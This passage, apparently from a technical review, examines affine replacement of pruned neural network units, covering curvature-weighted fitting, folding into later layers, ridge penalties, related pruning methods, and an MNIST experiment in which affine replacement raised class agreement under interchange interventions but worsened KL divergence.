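This is a weighted regression. Where the curvature is positive, its target on input s is aₛ − gₛ/hₛ, the value that minimizes the quadratic approximation for that input. If the gradients are zero, the target is the unit's own value. If there are no parents, Φ is a single column of ones, and the equation becomes βΣhₛ = Σ(hₛaₛ − gₛ), which is the formula for the best constant.

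The gradients can also cancel without being zero on each input, because the equations contain only the sums Φᵀg. These sums are zero on the training data once the final layer is fully trained. Small changes to that layer's weights and biases then have no first-order effect on the loss, so the prediction errors for each class sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by any unit's activations. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because training may stop early or include a penalty on the weights, and the calibration set is usually a sample.

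For a small example, let a parent p take the values 0, 1 and 2 on three inputs, and let the removed unit r take the values 1, 3 and 5. With zero gradients and equal curvature, the normal equations are

3β + 3w = 9,
3β + 5w = 13.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w = 4, so w = 2 and β = 1. The rule r = 1 + 2p reproduces all three values.

Curvature affects the fit only when no affine function matches r exactly. If r were 1, 3 and 8, ordinary least squares would give 0.5 + 3.5p, with errors of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. If the middle input had four times the curvature of the others, the fit would become 3.5p, with errors of 1, 0.5 and 1. Weighting by curvature reduces the error where the loss is most sensitive but increases it elsewhere.

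### Folding the replacement into the network

The fitted rule doesn't need to run as a separate step. Suppose a later neuron computes 0.5p + 0.3r + 0.1 before its nonlinear function. Substituting r = 1 + 2p gives

0.5p + 0.3(1 + 2p) + 0.1 = 1.1p + 0.4.

The engineer changes the parent's outgoing weight from 0.5 to 1.1 and the bias from 0.1 to 0.4, then deletes r and its incoming weights. When p is 2 and r is 5, the original and edited networks both output 2.6. Mean replacement would set r to 3, making the output 0.5p + 1. When p is 0, 1 and 2, that gives 1, 1.5 and 2 instead of the original 0.4, 1.5 and 2.6.

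After folding, the smaller network computes exactly what the larger one would with the replacement in place, so any error comes from the fit. Folding works because the next step is a weighted sum and the regression uses activations taken after r's nonlinear function.

If several removed units share a parent, their contributions to its outgoing weights add up. For example, if an engineer keeps 20 of the 100 units in a layer that feeds 10 outputs, and gives each removed unit four parents, the rules contain 80 × 5 = 400 fitted numbers, but the folded output layer has only 210 weights and biases. Quite different sets of rules can therefore produce the same reduced network, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single rule.

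### Choosing the parents

Asiaee ranks the retained units by the absolute value of their correlation with the removed unit and takes the top few, for example 2, 4 or 8. The absolute value makes sense because a negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size.

This rule is quick, but it scores each parent separately, so it can select near-duplicates. Suppose r = x + y, where x and y are independent units with variances 2 and 1, and the layer also contains an exact copy of x. The correlation with r is 0.82 for x and its copy, and 0.58 for y. The top two parents are therefore x and its copy, which together explain two thirds of r's variance, while x and y would explain all of it.

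A later version of the work, *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, also tries choosing parents at random and by a correlation rule that takes outgoing weights into account. If random parents do as well as correlated ones, any benefit probably comes from the extra fitted weights and not from finding the units most closely related to the removed one.

The method replaces a removed unit with a constant unless an affine function of the remaining units has a strictly lower estimated loss. This test is weak because, without a penalty on the weights, an affine function can always match the constant on the calibration set with zero weights, and even a chance correlation lets it do slightly better.

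### The ridge penalty

Strongly correlated parents can also make the weights unstable. If two parents p and q are equal on every calibration input, the rules 2p, p + q and 50p − 48q all fit equally well. But if an interchange intervention raises p by 1 and leaves q unchanged, the three replacements rise by 2, 1 and 50 respectively.

Ridge regression discourages the third rule by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared fitted numbers and λ sets the strength. Of the three rules, p + q has the smallest penalty. In the normal equations, the penalty adds λ to each diagonal entry of ΦᵀDΦ. Those entries can be small even with thousands of inputs, because the curvature is close to zero wherever the model is confident, so a λ that looks negligible may have a noticeable effect.

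*Causal Mechanism Reduction* penalises the intercept as well as the weights. In the example with p and r, λ = 1 changes the rule from 1 + 2p to 1 + 1.67p, and the average replacement falls from 3 to 2.67. If the penalty applied only to the weight, the rule would be 1.67 + 1.33p and the average would stay at 3. As λ grows, the rule approaches zero ablation if the intercept is penalised and mean ablation if it is not. Penalising the intercept therefore seems worse for units with large means, although the difference is slight when λ is small.

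### Deciding which units to remove

Before fitting anything, the experimenter must decide which units to keep. One simple score is activation variance, since a unit that barely varies is already almost constant. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes the units that vary least, replaces them with their means and shifts those means into the next layer's biases.

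Asiaee multiplies a unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, because variance alone does not measure how strongly later layers respond to the unit. In the last hidden layer, this product equals the average squared change in the logits from replacing the unit with its mean. A unit with variance 4 and a sum of squared weights of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with variance 1 and a sum of 1 scores 1. Ranking by variance alone would remove the second unit first, even though the average squared change in the logits from removing it is 25 times as large.

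The product also doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. The unit's variance rises by a factor of 100 and its squared outgoing weights fall by the same factor, so the product stays the same. Such rescaling can completely change a ranking by variance alone. However, the product can be high for a unit that adds the same amount to every logit, even though such a unit cannot affect the probabilities. The curvature formula correctly gives this unit a score of zero, because equal outgoing weights have zero variance.

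The original paper derives the variance score from the quadratic estimate by assuming equal curvature and gradients that average zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* corrects this by requiring a zero gradient on every input. For the u that is 2 or 4, with a curvature of 2 everywhere, replacing u with 3 gives an estimated increase in loss of 1 if all the gradients are zero. If the gradients are −1 when u is 2 and +1 when u is 4, they still average zero, but the estimated increase is 0. If the signs are reversed, it is 2. In all three cases the best constant is 3 and the variance is 1, but the variance equals the estimated increase only in the first.

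Both scores are based on replacing the unit with a constant, so they don't measure how well the retained units could predict it. A unit with high variance may be an exact copy of a retained unit, in which case it can be removed without any error. Both scores also treat removals as independent. If two removed units each contribute an error of 1 to a logit on the same input, the squared error is 4, but adding their separate squared errors gives 2. If their outgoing weights have opposite signs, the errors may cancel.

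### Earlier methods for repairing a pruned network

Concern about interactions of this kind goes back to the early years of neural network pruning. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used second derivatives to decide which individual weights to delete. For simplicity, they ignored interactions between weights, which meant treating the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, as diagonal. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), found strong interactions in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian H. When it deletes a weight w_q, it changes all the weights by

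δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q,

where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The estimated increase in error is w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

For a linear neuron, Optimal Brain Surgeon's update is the same as fitting and folding. Suppose the neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Let the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² be 2, 1 and 1. Deleting w₁ alone raises the loss by 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises w₂ by 1, which halves that increase. Least squares gives the same answer, because the best prediction of x₁ from x₂ without an intercept has a slope of 1. Folding that prediction into the neuron adds 1 × w₁ = 1 to w₂.

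Hassibi and Stork showed the benefit on small networks trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of the three methods compared, only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weight in every case. In the nine-weight network shown in detail, it kept the error at zero without retraining, while the networks pruned by the other two methods could not learn the task even with retraining. Hassibi and Stork also added a small constant to the Hessian, which works like a ridge penalty on large changes to the weights and so keeps the quadratic approximation more reliable. Asiaee's penalty has a slightly different effect, because it shrinks the fitted numbers towards zero rather than the replacement towards the unit's original value.

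Later methods removed whole neurons. *Neuron Merging* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) pairs each removed neuron with the retained neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. If two ReLU neurons without biases have incoming weights of (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second always outputs twice as much as the first. An engineer can delete the second and add twice its outgoing weights to those of the first, without needing any data.

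Kim and colleagues proved that neuron merging can use at most one parent per neuron, with a positive multiplier, because ReLU does not preserve sums. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. Affine replacement works with activations instead of incoming weights, so it can use several parents with weights of either sign. However, it needs calibration data and is not guaranteed to be exact. Data-based reconstruction is older than neuron merging. He and colleagues had already used sparse regression to select channels (the units of an image network) and least squares to restore the next layer's output.

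### Recent versions

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to larger networks, usually with every retained unit as a parent. *LinDeps* (2025) finds channels that are nearly linear combinations of others and folds the combinations into the next layer. *GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a ridge penalty and works with any rule for choosing which units to remove. The penalty is proportional to the average squared activation, so its relative strength is the same in layers with large and small activations. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) also uses ridge regression without an intercept. *CORP* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) includes an unpenalised intercept. The table describes the basic form of each method.

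| Method | Parents per removed unit | Intercept | How the rule is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* | none | the unit's mean | average activation |
| Kim and colleagues | one | none | similarity of incoming weights |
| *LinDeps* | all retained | none | least squares |
| Tang and colleagues | all retained | none | ridge regression |
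| *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* | all retained | none | ridge regression |
| Zhang and Yang | all retained | yes, unpenalised | ridge regression |
| Asiaee | a few | yes, penalised | curvature-weighted ridge regression with a gradient term |

Without an intercept, the replacement is zero whenever all the parents are zero. In the example with p and r, the best rule would be 2.6p, which gives 0, 2.6 and 5.2 instead of 1, 3 and 5.

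Other methods skip the individual rules and fit the next layer's weights directly. *COEC* (2026) treats pruning in language models as the problem of reproducing a layer's original output from the channels that remain. *RCPU* (2025) describes a ridge version that penalises movement away from the original weights, and proposes a rotation-constrained correction. Tang and colleagues show that, in their setting, fitting the weights directly gives the same result as using the individual rules. Work on merging has also continued separately. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) extends merging to sigmoid neurons, whose output does not double when their input doubles, and examines what weights and activation values each contribute.

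Zhang and Yang give a formula for the error that remains after fitting, which extends the earlier comparison of zeros, means and resampled values. With μ and σ² again the unit's mean and variance, and ρ the correlation between the unit and its best affine prediction, the average squared error in the later score is:

| Replacement | Error | With μ = 3, σ² = 1, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | σ² + μ² | 10 |
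| Resampled value | 2σ² | 2 |
| Mean | σ² | 1 |
| Affine | σ²(1 − ρ²) | 0.36 |

So by this measure, affine replacement is never worse than the mean on the inputs used for fitting. On new inputs, Zhang and Yang bound the error with three terms: the part of the removed units that no affine rule can predict, the uncertainty from a limited calibration set, and any change in how the activations vary together. The second term grows with the number of parents, which is a reason to use only a few when data is scarce. The third matters especially for interpretability, because interchange interventions that swap retained units independently of each other break the correlations the rules depend on.

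These methods have been tested mainly on ordinary inputs. For example, Zhang and Yang removed half of the hidden units and half of the attention dimensions from DeiT-Huge, a large image model, and it still classified 83.24 percent of ImageNet images correctly without retraining. This is impressive for compression, but it does not show whether the smaller model responds to internal interventions as the original does.

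When a method prunes several layers, errors also build up from one layer to the next. For language models, Tang and colleagues recompute the activation statistics after pruning each layer, so that the next layer is fitted on the inputs it will receive in the pruned model. Zhang and Yang fit every layer from one pass through the unpruned model. This is faster and lets them solve all the regressions in parallel, but the fits for later layers don't correct the errors from earlier ones.

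### Whether an affine replacement removes the unit

Folding a unit into its neighbours removes the unit's incoming weights and its calculation from the network. But the unit's replacement still depends on the input, so this is not a total ablation and may mislead an experimenter who wants to know what the unit contributed.

Researchers have argued over a very similar question in feature attribution, the study of how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. A common tool is the Shapley value from game theory, which is calculated by comparing a model's expected output with and without knowledge of a feature, for many combinations of other known features. The unknown features still need values. Researchers can draw these without regard to the known features, which is called marginal or interventional replacement, or from the values that occur together with the known ones, which is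 called conditional or observational replacement.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that marginal replacement is the correct way to drop a feature. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they objected that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for conditional replacement in risk management, because marginal replacement tests a model on combinations of features that never occur and can give implausibly large credit to correlated features.

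Chen, Janizek and colleagues illustrated the difference in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal Shapley values gave it no importance. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model uses. Giving importance to an unused feature would be an error in an account of how the model works, but it could help someone check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic.

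Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice between the marginal and conditional methods depends on the purpose. They describe the marginal method as true to the model and the conditional method as true to the data, and they ran two experiments to support their conclusion. In the first, they explained a loan model's predictions for hypothetical applicants, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the features were chosen by marginal ranking. This test strongly favours the marginal method, because a feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model is exactly the change caused by setting it to its average. In the second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Conditional rankings found more of the 40, because they shared credit among correlated genes that a sparse model had ignored.

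Constants and independently resampled values correspond to marginal replacement, because they ignore the retained units. Affine replacement is closer to conditional replacement. With zero gradients, equal curvature and no ridge penalty, it inserts the best linear estimate of the removed unit's average value given its parents. If the activations follow a joint normal distribution, this estimate is exactly the conditional average. ReLU activations do not follow a joint normal distribution, and an affine rule can produce negative values, which a ReLU unit never outputs. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) describes the need to estimate conditional averages as a disadvantage of the conditional approach in general.

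The two kinds of replacement agree when the removed and retained units are independent, since the best weights are then zero and the affine rule reduces to the mean. They differ most when the parents predict the removed unit perfectly. In the example, replacing r with 1 + 2p changes nothing on ordinary inputs, so an importance score based on this replacement would be zero, even though the original neuron uses r with a weight of 0.3. The score measures what r adds beyond its parents, which is useful for deciding what to delete, but it doesn't measure how much the original network relies on r.

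Folding also transfers r's influence to p. Changing p alone by 1 changes the later neuron by 0.5 in the original network and by 1.1 in the reduced one. When the input itself changes, p and r move together, so the later neuron changes by 1.1 in both networks. The two units are in the same layer, so neither causes the other, and their correlation comes from the earlier activations and inputs they share. The fitted rule turns this correlation into a causal link from p to r's replacement.

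The reduced network is therefore true to the data on ordinary inputs, but it may not be true to the model when an experimenter intervenes on the parents. Asiaee's test of a reduced network excludes interventions on removed units, which no longer exist there, but includes interventions on retained units. Each intervention that changes a parent also changes the replacements that depend on it.

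## The digit-classifier experiment: better class agreement, worse probabilities

In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee compared affine and constant replacement on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When most of one layer was removed, the network with affine replacements chose the same class as the original more often than the network with constants did, but its probabilities were much further from the original's.

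### The network and the test

The images come from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by two layers of 512 units and ten logits. The intact network classifies about 98 percent of test images correctly.

Asiaee removed units only from the second layer and kept 64 or 128 of its 512 units. Each removed unit was replaced by either a constant or an affine function of 4 or 16 parents, fitted with the curvature-weighted regression described in the previous section. The ridge penalty was 0.0001 or 0.01.

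The test used interchange interventions. Each one pairs a base image with a source image and gives every retained unit a 50 percent chance of taking its value from the source. Asiaee ran 2,000 interventions for each reduced network and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

Interchange agreement (IIA) and KL divergence again compare the original and reduced networks after the same swap in both. During a swap, the units that were removed from the reduced network keep their base-image values in the original. Constant replacements also stay fixed, but affine replacements depend on the units that stay, so they can change if the swap gives those units values from the source image.

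A real digit is unlikely to produce the mixture of activations that results from swapping half of the retained units. Asiaee's results with constants and more retained units indicate how hard this test is. With 384 units kept, accuracy on ordinary images was 98.1 percent, IIA was 0.952 and the KL divergence was 0.035. With 256 kept, accuracy was still 98.0 percent, but IIA fell to 0.782 and KL rose to 0.578. The two networks responded differently to swaps despite having almost the same accuracy on ordinary images.

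### What affine replacement changed

The table gives the result with affine replacement minus the result with constants. A positive number is an improvement for IIA and accuracy, but for KL it means the probabilities are further from the original network's.

| Units kept | Parents | Ridge penalty | IIA | Accuracy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 0.0001 | +0.049 | +0.056 | +1.23 |
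| 64 | 4 | 0.01 | +0.052 | +0.056 | +0.81 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.0001 | +0.039 | +0.059 | +1.94 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.01 | +0.051 | +0.059 | +1.18 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.0001 | +0.013 | +0.005 | +0.69 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.01 | +0.015 | +0.005 | +0.46 |
| 128 | 16 | 0.0001 | +0.011 | +0.005 | +0.98 |
| 128 | 16 | 0.01 | +0.014 | +0.005 | +0.61 |

In all eight settings, affine replacement improved IIA and accuracy and worsened KL, and none of the 24 confidence intervals includes zero. With 64 units kept, 16 parents and a penalty of 0.01, the 95 percent intervals for the change are 0.036 to 0.066 for IIA, 0.033 to 0.089 for accuracy and 1.02 to 1.31 for KL. The gain in IIA means about 100 more of the 2,000 swaps ended in the same class. The rise in KL is about twice the total divergence that Asiaee measured when keeping 256 units and replacing the rest with constants.

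The gains shrink quickly as the network keeps more units. Going from 64 to 128 units cut the IIA gain by about three quarters and the accuracy gain by about nine tenths, but cut the extra KL by only about half.

Using 16 parents instead of 4 increased the extra KL by 31 to 58 percent. Accuracy rose slightly, but the IIA gain was a little smaller in every case. The larger ridge penalty reduced the extra KL by 33 to 39 percent and slightly improved IIA, while accuracy hardly changed. A larger penalty and fewer parents therefore worked better overall, but even the best of these settings left KL well above its level with constants.

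These figures are differences, and the agreement itself was low. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee tested the same architecture and measured an IIA of 0.462 for affine replacement with 64 units kept, again with half of the retained units swapped. The reduced network disagreed with the original on more than half of these swaps, so it is a poor model of how the original responds to them, even if it is better than the alternative.

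### Asiaee's explanation

Asiaee attributes the result to capacity, the number of adjustable weights. An affine replacement has more weights than a constant, which helps it preserve the top class but "also amplifies distributional distortion". Asiaee also suggests that affine replacements may overfit the calibration set or optimise a measure that does not lead to a low KL divergence under swaps.

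The effects of parent count and ridge penalty fit this account, since KL got worse with more weights and better with a stronger penalty on them. But the account mostly describes the pattern rather than explaining it. Ordinary overfitting should also lower accuracy on test images, yet accuracy was slightly higher with 16 parents than with 4. The extra weights seem to cause harm that doesn't show up in the top class on ordinary images.

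Two more specific explanations follow from the fitting equations and the design of the test. The calculations below are not Asiaee's, and nobody has yet checked how much either effect contributes to the MNIST result.

### When the parents are swapped and the removed unit is not

The first explanation starts from the fact that the two networks treat removed units differently. Suppose that a removed unit r has two parents, a and b, and that r = 3a − 2b on every ordinary image, with each unit measured from its average. On the base image, a and b are both 1, so r is also 1. On the source image, both parents are −1. If the swap changes only a, the affine replacement becomes 3 × (−1) − 2 × 1 = −5, while r in the original network is still 1. The replacement was exact before the swap and is now wrong by 6, whereas a constant set to the mean, 0, would be wrong by only 1.

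A general formula shows when this is a problem. Let σ² be the variance of the removed unit, wₖ the weight on parent k, and vₖ that parent's variance. Let R² be the share of σ² that the affine rule explains on ordinary inputs. The formula assumes that the rule is fitted by ordinary least squares with an intercept and no curvature weights, gradient term or penalty. It also assumes that the base and source images are drawn independently.

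Swapping doesn't change any parent's average, so the expected squared error is the variance of r, minus twice the covariance between r and its replacement, plus the variance of the replacement.

1. On ordinary inputs, the covariance between r and a least-squares prediction is R²σ², which is also the variance of the prediction. During a swap with probability 0.5, each parent keeps its base value half of the time. The other half of the time, its value is unrelated to r. The covariance is therefore R²σ²/2.
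2. Each parent's own variance stays the same, so the parents' separate contributions to the variance of the replacement still add up to V = Σₖwₖ²vₖ.
3. The covariances between parents contribute the remaining R²σ² − V on ordinary inputs. During a swap, two parents come from the same image only half of the time, so this contribution is halved. The variance of the replacement becomes V + (R²σ² − V)/2, or (R²σ² + V)/2.

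Putting these together gives

error = σ²(1 − R²/2) + V/2.

A constant set to the mean has an error of σ², whatever happens to the retained units. Affine replacement is therefore better only when V is smaller than R²σ², which means that the weighted parents reinforce one another on ordinary inputs and their sum varies more than it would if they were independent. If they mostly cancel, affine replacement is worse than the mean, however well it fits ordinary inputs. With a single parent, V equals R²σ² and the two methods have the same error.

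The next table shows two cases. In both, the parents have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the affine rule is perfect on ordinary inputs. The four swap patterns are equally likely.

| Parents taken from the source | Error with weights 3 and −2 | Error with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 18 | 0.5 |
| second only | 8 | 0.5 |
| both | 3.2 | 1.95 |
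| Average, affine | 7.3 | 0.74 |
| Average, mean | 1.6 | 0.98 |

With weights of 3 and −2, the two terms nearly cancel on ordinary images because the parents are so similar, but swapping only one parent breaks the cancellation. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the same swap changes the replacement only slightly.

Large weights of opposite sign can arise whenever parents are strongly correlated, as in the earlier rule 50p − 48q, and Asiaee's method tends to choose similar units as parents. Such cancellation is more likely with more parents and less likely with a ridge penalty, so this explanation predicts both patterns in the KL results. It also predicts that ordinary accuracy need not fall, because weights that cancel do no harm while the parents move together.

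The averages can also hide a few very large errors. In the first case, the affine replacement is exactly right in a quarter of the runs, while the mean replacement usually has some error in all of them. A measure that counts only correct runs could favour the affine replacement even though its average squared error is more than four times as large. With 16 parents, at least one almost always changes, so real errors would be spread more smoothly than in this example.

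The formula describes one removed unit, but Asiaee removed 448 when keeping 64. The parents of all 448 must come from the same 64 retained units, so a single swap can disturb many replacements. The replacements' errors may add up or cancel in the logits, depending on the outgoing weights. The formula also doesn't exactly match Asiaee's rules, because they use curvature weights, a penalty and a gradient term.

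### When units fitted separately overshoot together

The second explanation involves the gradient term, which can move a replacement away from the unit's normal activation to improve accuracy. The fit calculates this shift for each removed unit as if every other unit kept its original value.

Take a model with two classes that gives the correct label a probability of p. The loss is −ln p. If z is the log-odds of the correct label (its logit minus the other one), the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p) and its curvature is p(1 − p). A quadratic approximation with this slope and curvature reaches its minimum when z rises by

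(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)] = 1/p.

If a removed unit contributes to z with weight v, its gradient is −v(1 − p) and its curvature is v²p(1 − p), so the regression's target is the unit's normal activation plus 1/(vp). Reaching that target would change z by v × 1/(vp), which is again 1/p. Because the weight cancels, even a unit with very little influence on the output has a target that would change the output as much as any other unit's target would.

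If p is 0.9, the log-odds are 2.20, and each target would add another 1.11. One replacement that reached its target would raise p to about 0.965, for a KL divergence of 0.04 from the original probabilities. If ten replacements all reached their targets, the log-odds would rise to 13.3, and the probability of the other class would fall from 0.1 to less than two in a million. The KL divergence would be about 1.0, even though the top class would be unchanged and correct. Fitting the ten units jointly would avoid this, because the quadratic approximation would then give a total increase of 1.11 for all ten.

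Real replacements cannot reach these targets on every image, because a constant has the same value for the whole dataset and an affine rule can only use information in its parents. The gradients also largely cancel when the final layer is fully trained, as the previous section explained. If they cancelled perfectly on the calibration set, the gradient term would have no effect on the fitted rule.

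But even a small remainder can matter when hundreds of separate fits each correct for it. Suppose the model's probabilities p for one class add up to 1 less than the number of calibration images in that class, and p(1 − p) adds up to 100 over the calibration set. Without a ridge penalty, each separate fit then raises the log-odds of that class by 0.01 on average, weighting each image by p(1 − p). Replacing 448 units separately would raise the log-odds by 4.48 in total, whereas a joint fit would raise them by only 0.01.

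The same kind of remainder can occur for every parent. If the prediction errors on the calibration set are slightly correlated with a parent's activation, fitting each rule that uses the parent will shift the parent's weight to match that correlation. Rules with more parents can fit more of these correlations, and a ridge penalty reduces this effect. Parent count and penalty would therefore affect KL in the same way whether the cause is overshoot or swapped parents, so the pattern in Asiaee's results is not evidence for one over the other.

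This explanation must also be consistent with the rise in accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen if the replacements had pushed every image towards the same class, so any large overshoot must have pushed mostly towards the correct classes. This is possible because the parents carry information about the digit. The reduced network would then be overconfident on ordinary images but often right.

Asiaee also tested constant replacements with two scores for choosing units. One used gradients and curvature, and the other used the variance of each unit's contribution to the logits. With 256 units kept, both gave 98.0 percent accuracy, but the gradient-and-curvature score gave a lower IIA (0.732 versus 0.782) and a higher KL divergence (0.861 versus 0.578). Swapped parents cannot explain this gap because constants have no parents. Overshoot could, but so could the difference in which units the two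 scores keep.

### How the two measures can move in opposite directions

Both explanations of Asiaee's result require that class agreement can improve while KL divergence gets worse. This is possible because agreement depends only on the top class.

Suppose that the original model always gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One reduced model always answers 0.45 and 0.55. It never agrees on the top class, but its mistakes are mild, and its KL divergence is

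0.9 × ln(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.55) ≈ 0.45.

A second reduced model matches the original exactly in nine runs out of ten and outputs probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 in the other. The KL divergence in that run is 5.89, so the average is 0.59. This is worse than the first reduced model's average, even though the second model agrees with the original 90 percent of the time.

| Reduced model | Agreement | Mean KL | Mean KL, capped at 1 per run | Mean total variation |
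|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.45 and 0.55 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Exact nine times in ten, otherwise 0.001 and 0.999 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It can't exceed 1, so one extreme run has a limited effect on the average. KL has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh many exact matches. Capping KL in each run reverses its ranking of the two models, so anyone reporting capped KL should mention the cap.

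Research on compressed language models suggests that the MNIST result is unusual. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The alterations included rounding weights, deleting weights, removing layers and adding noise. For a given model and set of texts, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and nine kinds of alteration fell within about 5.5 percent of the same curve.

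A small change of size ε in the logits moves the gap between the top two tokens by an amount proportional to ε, and the number of changed choices grows in proportion. KL is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so it grows with ε². The number of changed choices therefore grows with the square root of KL.

The relation was less consistent across models and texts, where the same √KL could correspond to four times as many changed choices in one case as in another. Felicio traces much of the variation between texts to the averaging of KL over tokens. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so a given average KL means fewer changed choices than on ordinary text. The second reduced model in the table is an extreme case, with all of its divergence in one run out of ten. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models tested on different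 models and texts, with shares of changed choices at least 10 percent apart. The one with more changed choices had the lower KL in 11 percent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 percent.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found a similar difference in sensitivity when it compared a trained network with a formula for its predictions. Small mismatches had a large effect on KL, while agreement on the top token declined more gradually.

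Asiaee compared affine and constant replacements in the same network and on the same kind of images, the setting where Felicio found KL and class changes most closely linked. But Felicio measured normal runs, and the square-root relation held only up to about 0.25 nats. The MNIST differences are 0.46 to 1.94 nats, measured after swaps that mix two images. IIA and KL can both rise only if the errors from affine replacement are distributed differently from the errors from constant replacement. For example, affine replacement may change the class less often but make the reduced network confidently wrong more often. Overconfidence in the correct class would also raise KL without changing agreement, as in the example with ten replacements.

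Total variation would help distinguish probabilities that are worse overall from a few extreme errors. If affine replacement had a lower total variation than constants, the higher KL would come mainly from runs in which the reduced network gave almost no probability to a class that was plausible under the original. A histogram of KL over the 2,000 swaps would show this more directly.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

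The most useful missing measurement is KL at lower swap rates, including zero. If swapped parents cause the rise in KL, it should shrink as the swap rate falls, and on ordinary images the affine network should do at least as well as the one with constants. If overshoot causes the rise, the affine network should already have a high KL without any swap.

For a swap probability of q, the error formula becomes

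error = σ²[1 − (1 − 2q²)R²] + 2q(1 − q)V.

With weights of 3 and −2, the error of affine replacement falls from 7.3 at q = 0.5 to 2.4 at q = 0.1 and 1.2 at q = 0.05, while the error of mean replacement stays at 1.6. Affine replacement is therefore worse than mean replacement at q = 0.1 but better at q = 0.05. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, its error at q = 0.1 is 0.11, compared with 0.98 for mean replacement.

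Swapping every retained unit (q = 1) would also be a useful test, because the parents would again hold a natural combination of values and weights that normally cancel would do so. The error in the first case falls from 7.3 to 3.2. In the second it rises from 0.74 to 1.95, because the replacement now depends entirely on the source image while the original's removed unit still reflects the base image. A drop in KL between q = 0.5 and q = 1 would therefore point to large, opposing weights.

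Asiaee has already measured class agreement at two swap rates, comparing affine replacement with a method that removes the units whose activations vary least.

| Units kept | Affine, rate 0.5 | Variance-based, rate 0.5 | Affine, rate 0.1 | Variance-based, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.462 | 0.364 | 0.929 | 0.633 |
| 128 | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.956 | 0.917 |
| 256 | 0.559 | 0.689 | 0.984 | 0.990 |

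With 64 units kept, affine replacement is better by about 10 percentage points at the higher swap rate and 30 at the lower one. With 256 kept, it is 13 points worse at the higher rate and nearly equal at the lower one. Frequent swaps therefore hurt the affine network more, as the first explanation predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the two methods can keep different units. Overshoot also fits the results at the lower rate, since pushing the output towards the class that the original network already ranks highest would not reduce agreement.

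The same study compared class agreement with a capped KL score at swap rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The two scores were statistically indistinguishable up to 0.2, but at 0.5 fidelity was 0.674 by class agreement and 0.578 by capped KL. This confirms that the choice of measure matters more under heavy swapping. These scores don't establish the cause of the MNIST result, because they don't compare affine replacement with constants, and the cap would hide the extreme errors that may have caused the difference.

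Other measurements would test the two explanations more directly.

| Measurement | If swapped parents are responsible | If overshoot is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| KL on ordinary images | no higher than with constants | already higher |
| KL when affine replacements keep their base-image values during swaps | extra KL mostly disappears | extra KL mostly remains |
| KL after fitting without the gradient term | little change | large fall |
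| KL after fitting all removed units jointly | little change unless the weights shrink | large fall |
| Log-odds of the correct class on ordinary images | close to the original's | too high |

The second of these is the cleanest test of the swap explanation. The experimenter would calculate every affine replacement on the base image and keep it fixed while swapping the retained units. The replacements would no longer change with their parents, but any overshoot on the base image would remain.

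The third needs only a change to the regression, and Zhang and Yang already fit their rules without a gradient term. When the targets are the removed units' own activations, fitting the units one at a time gives the same rules as fitting them together, so the hundreds of replacements have no shared error in the labels to correct at once. The rules could still contain large weights that cancel on ordinary images and fail during swaps.

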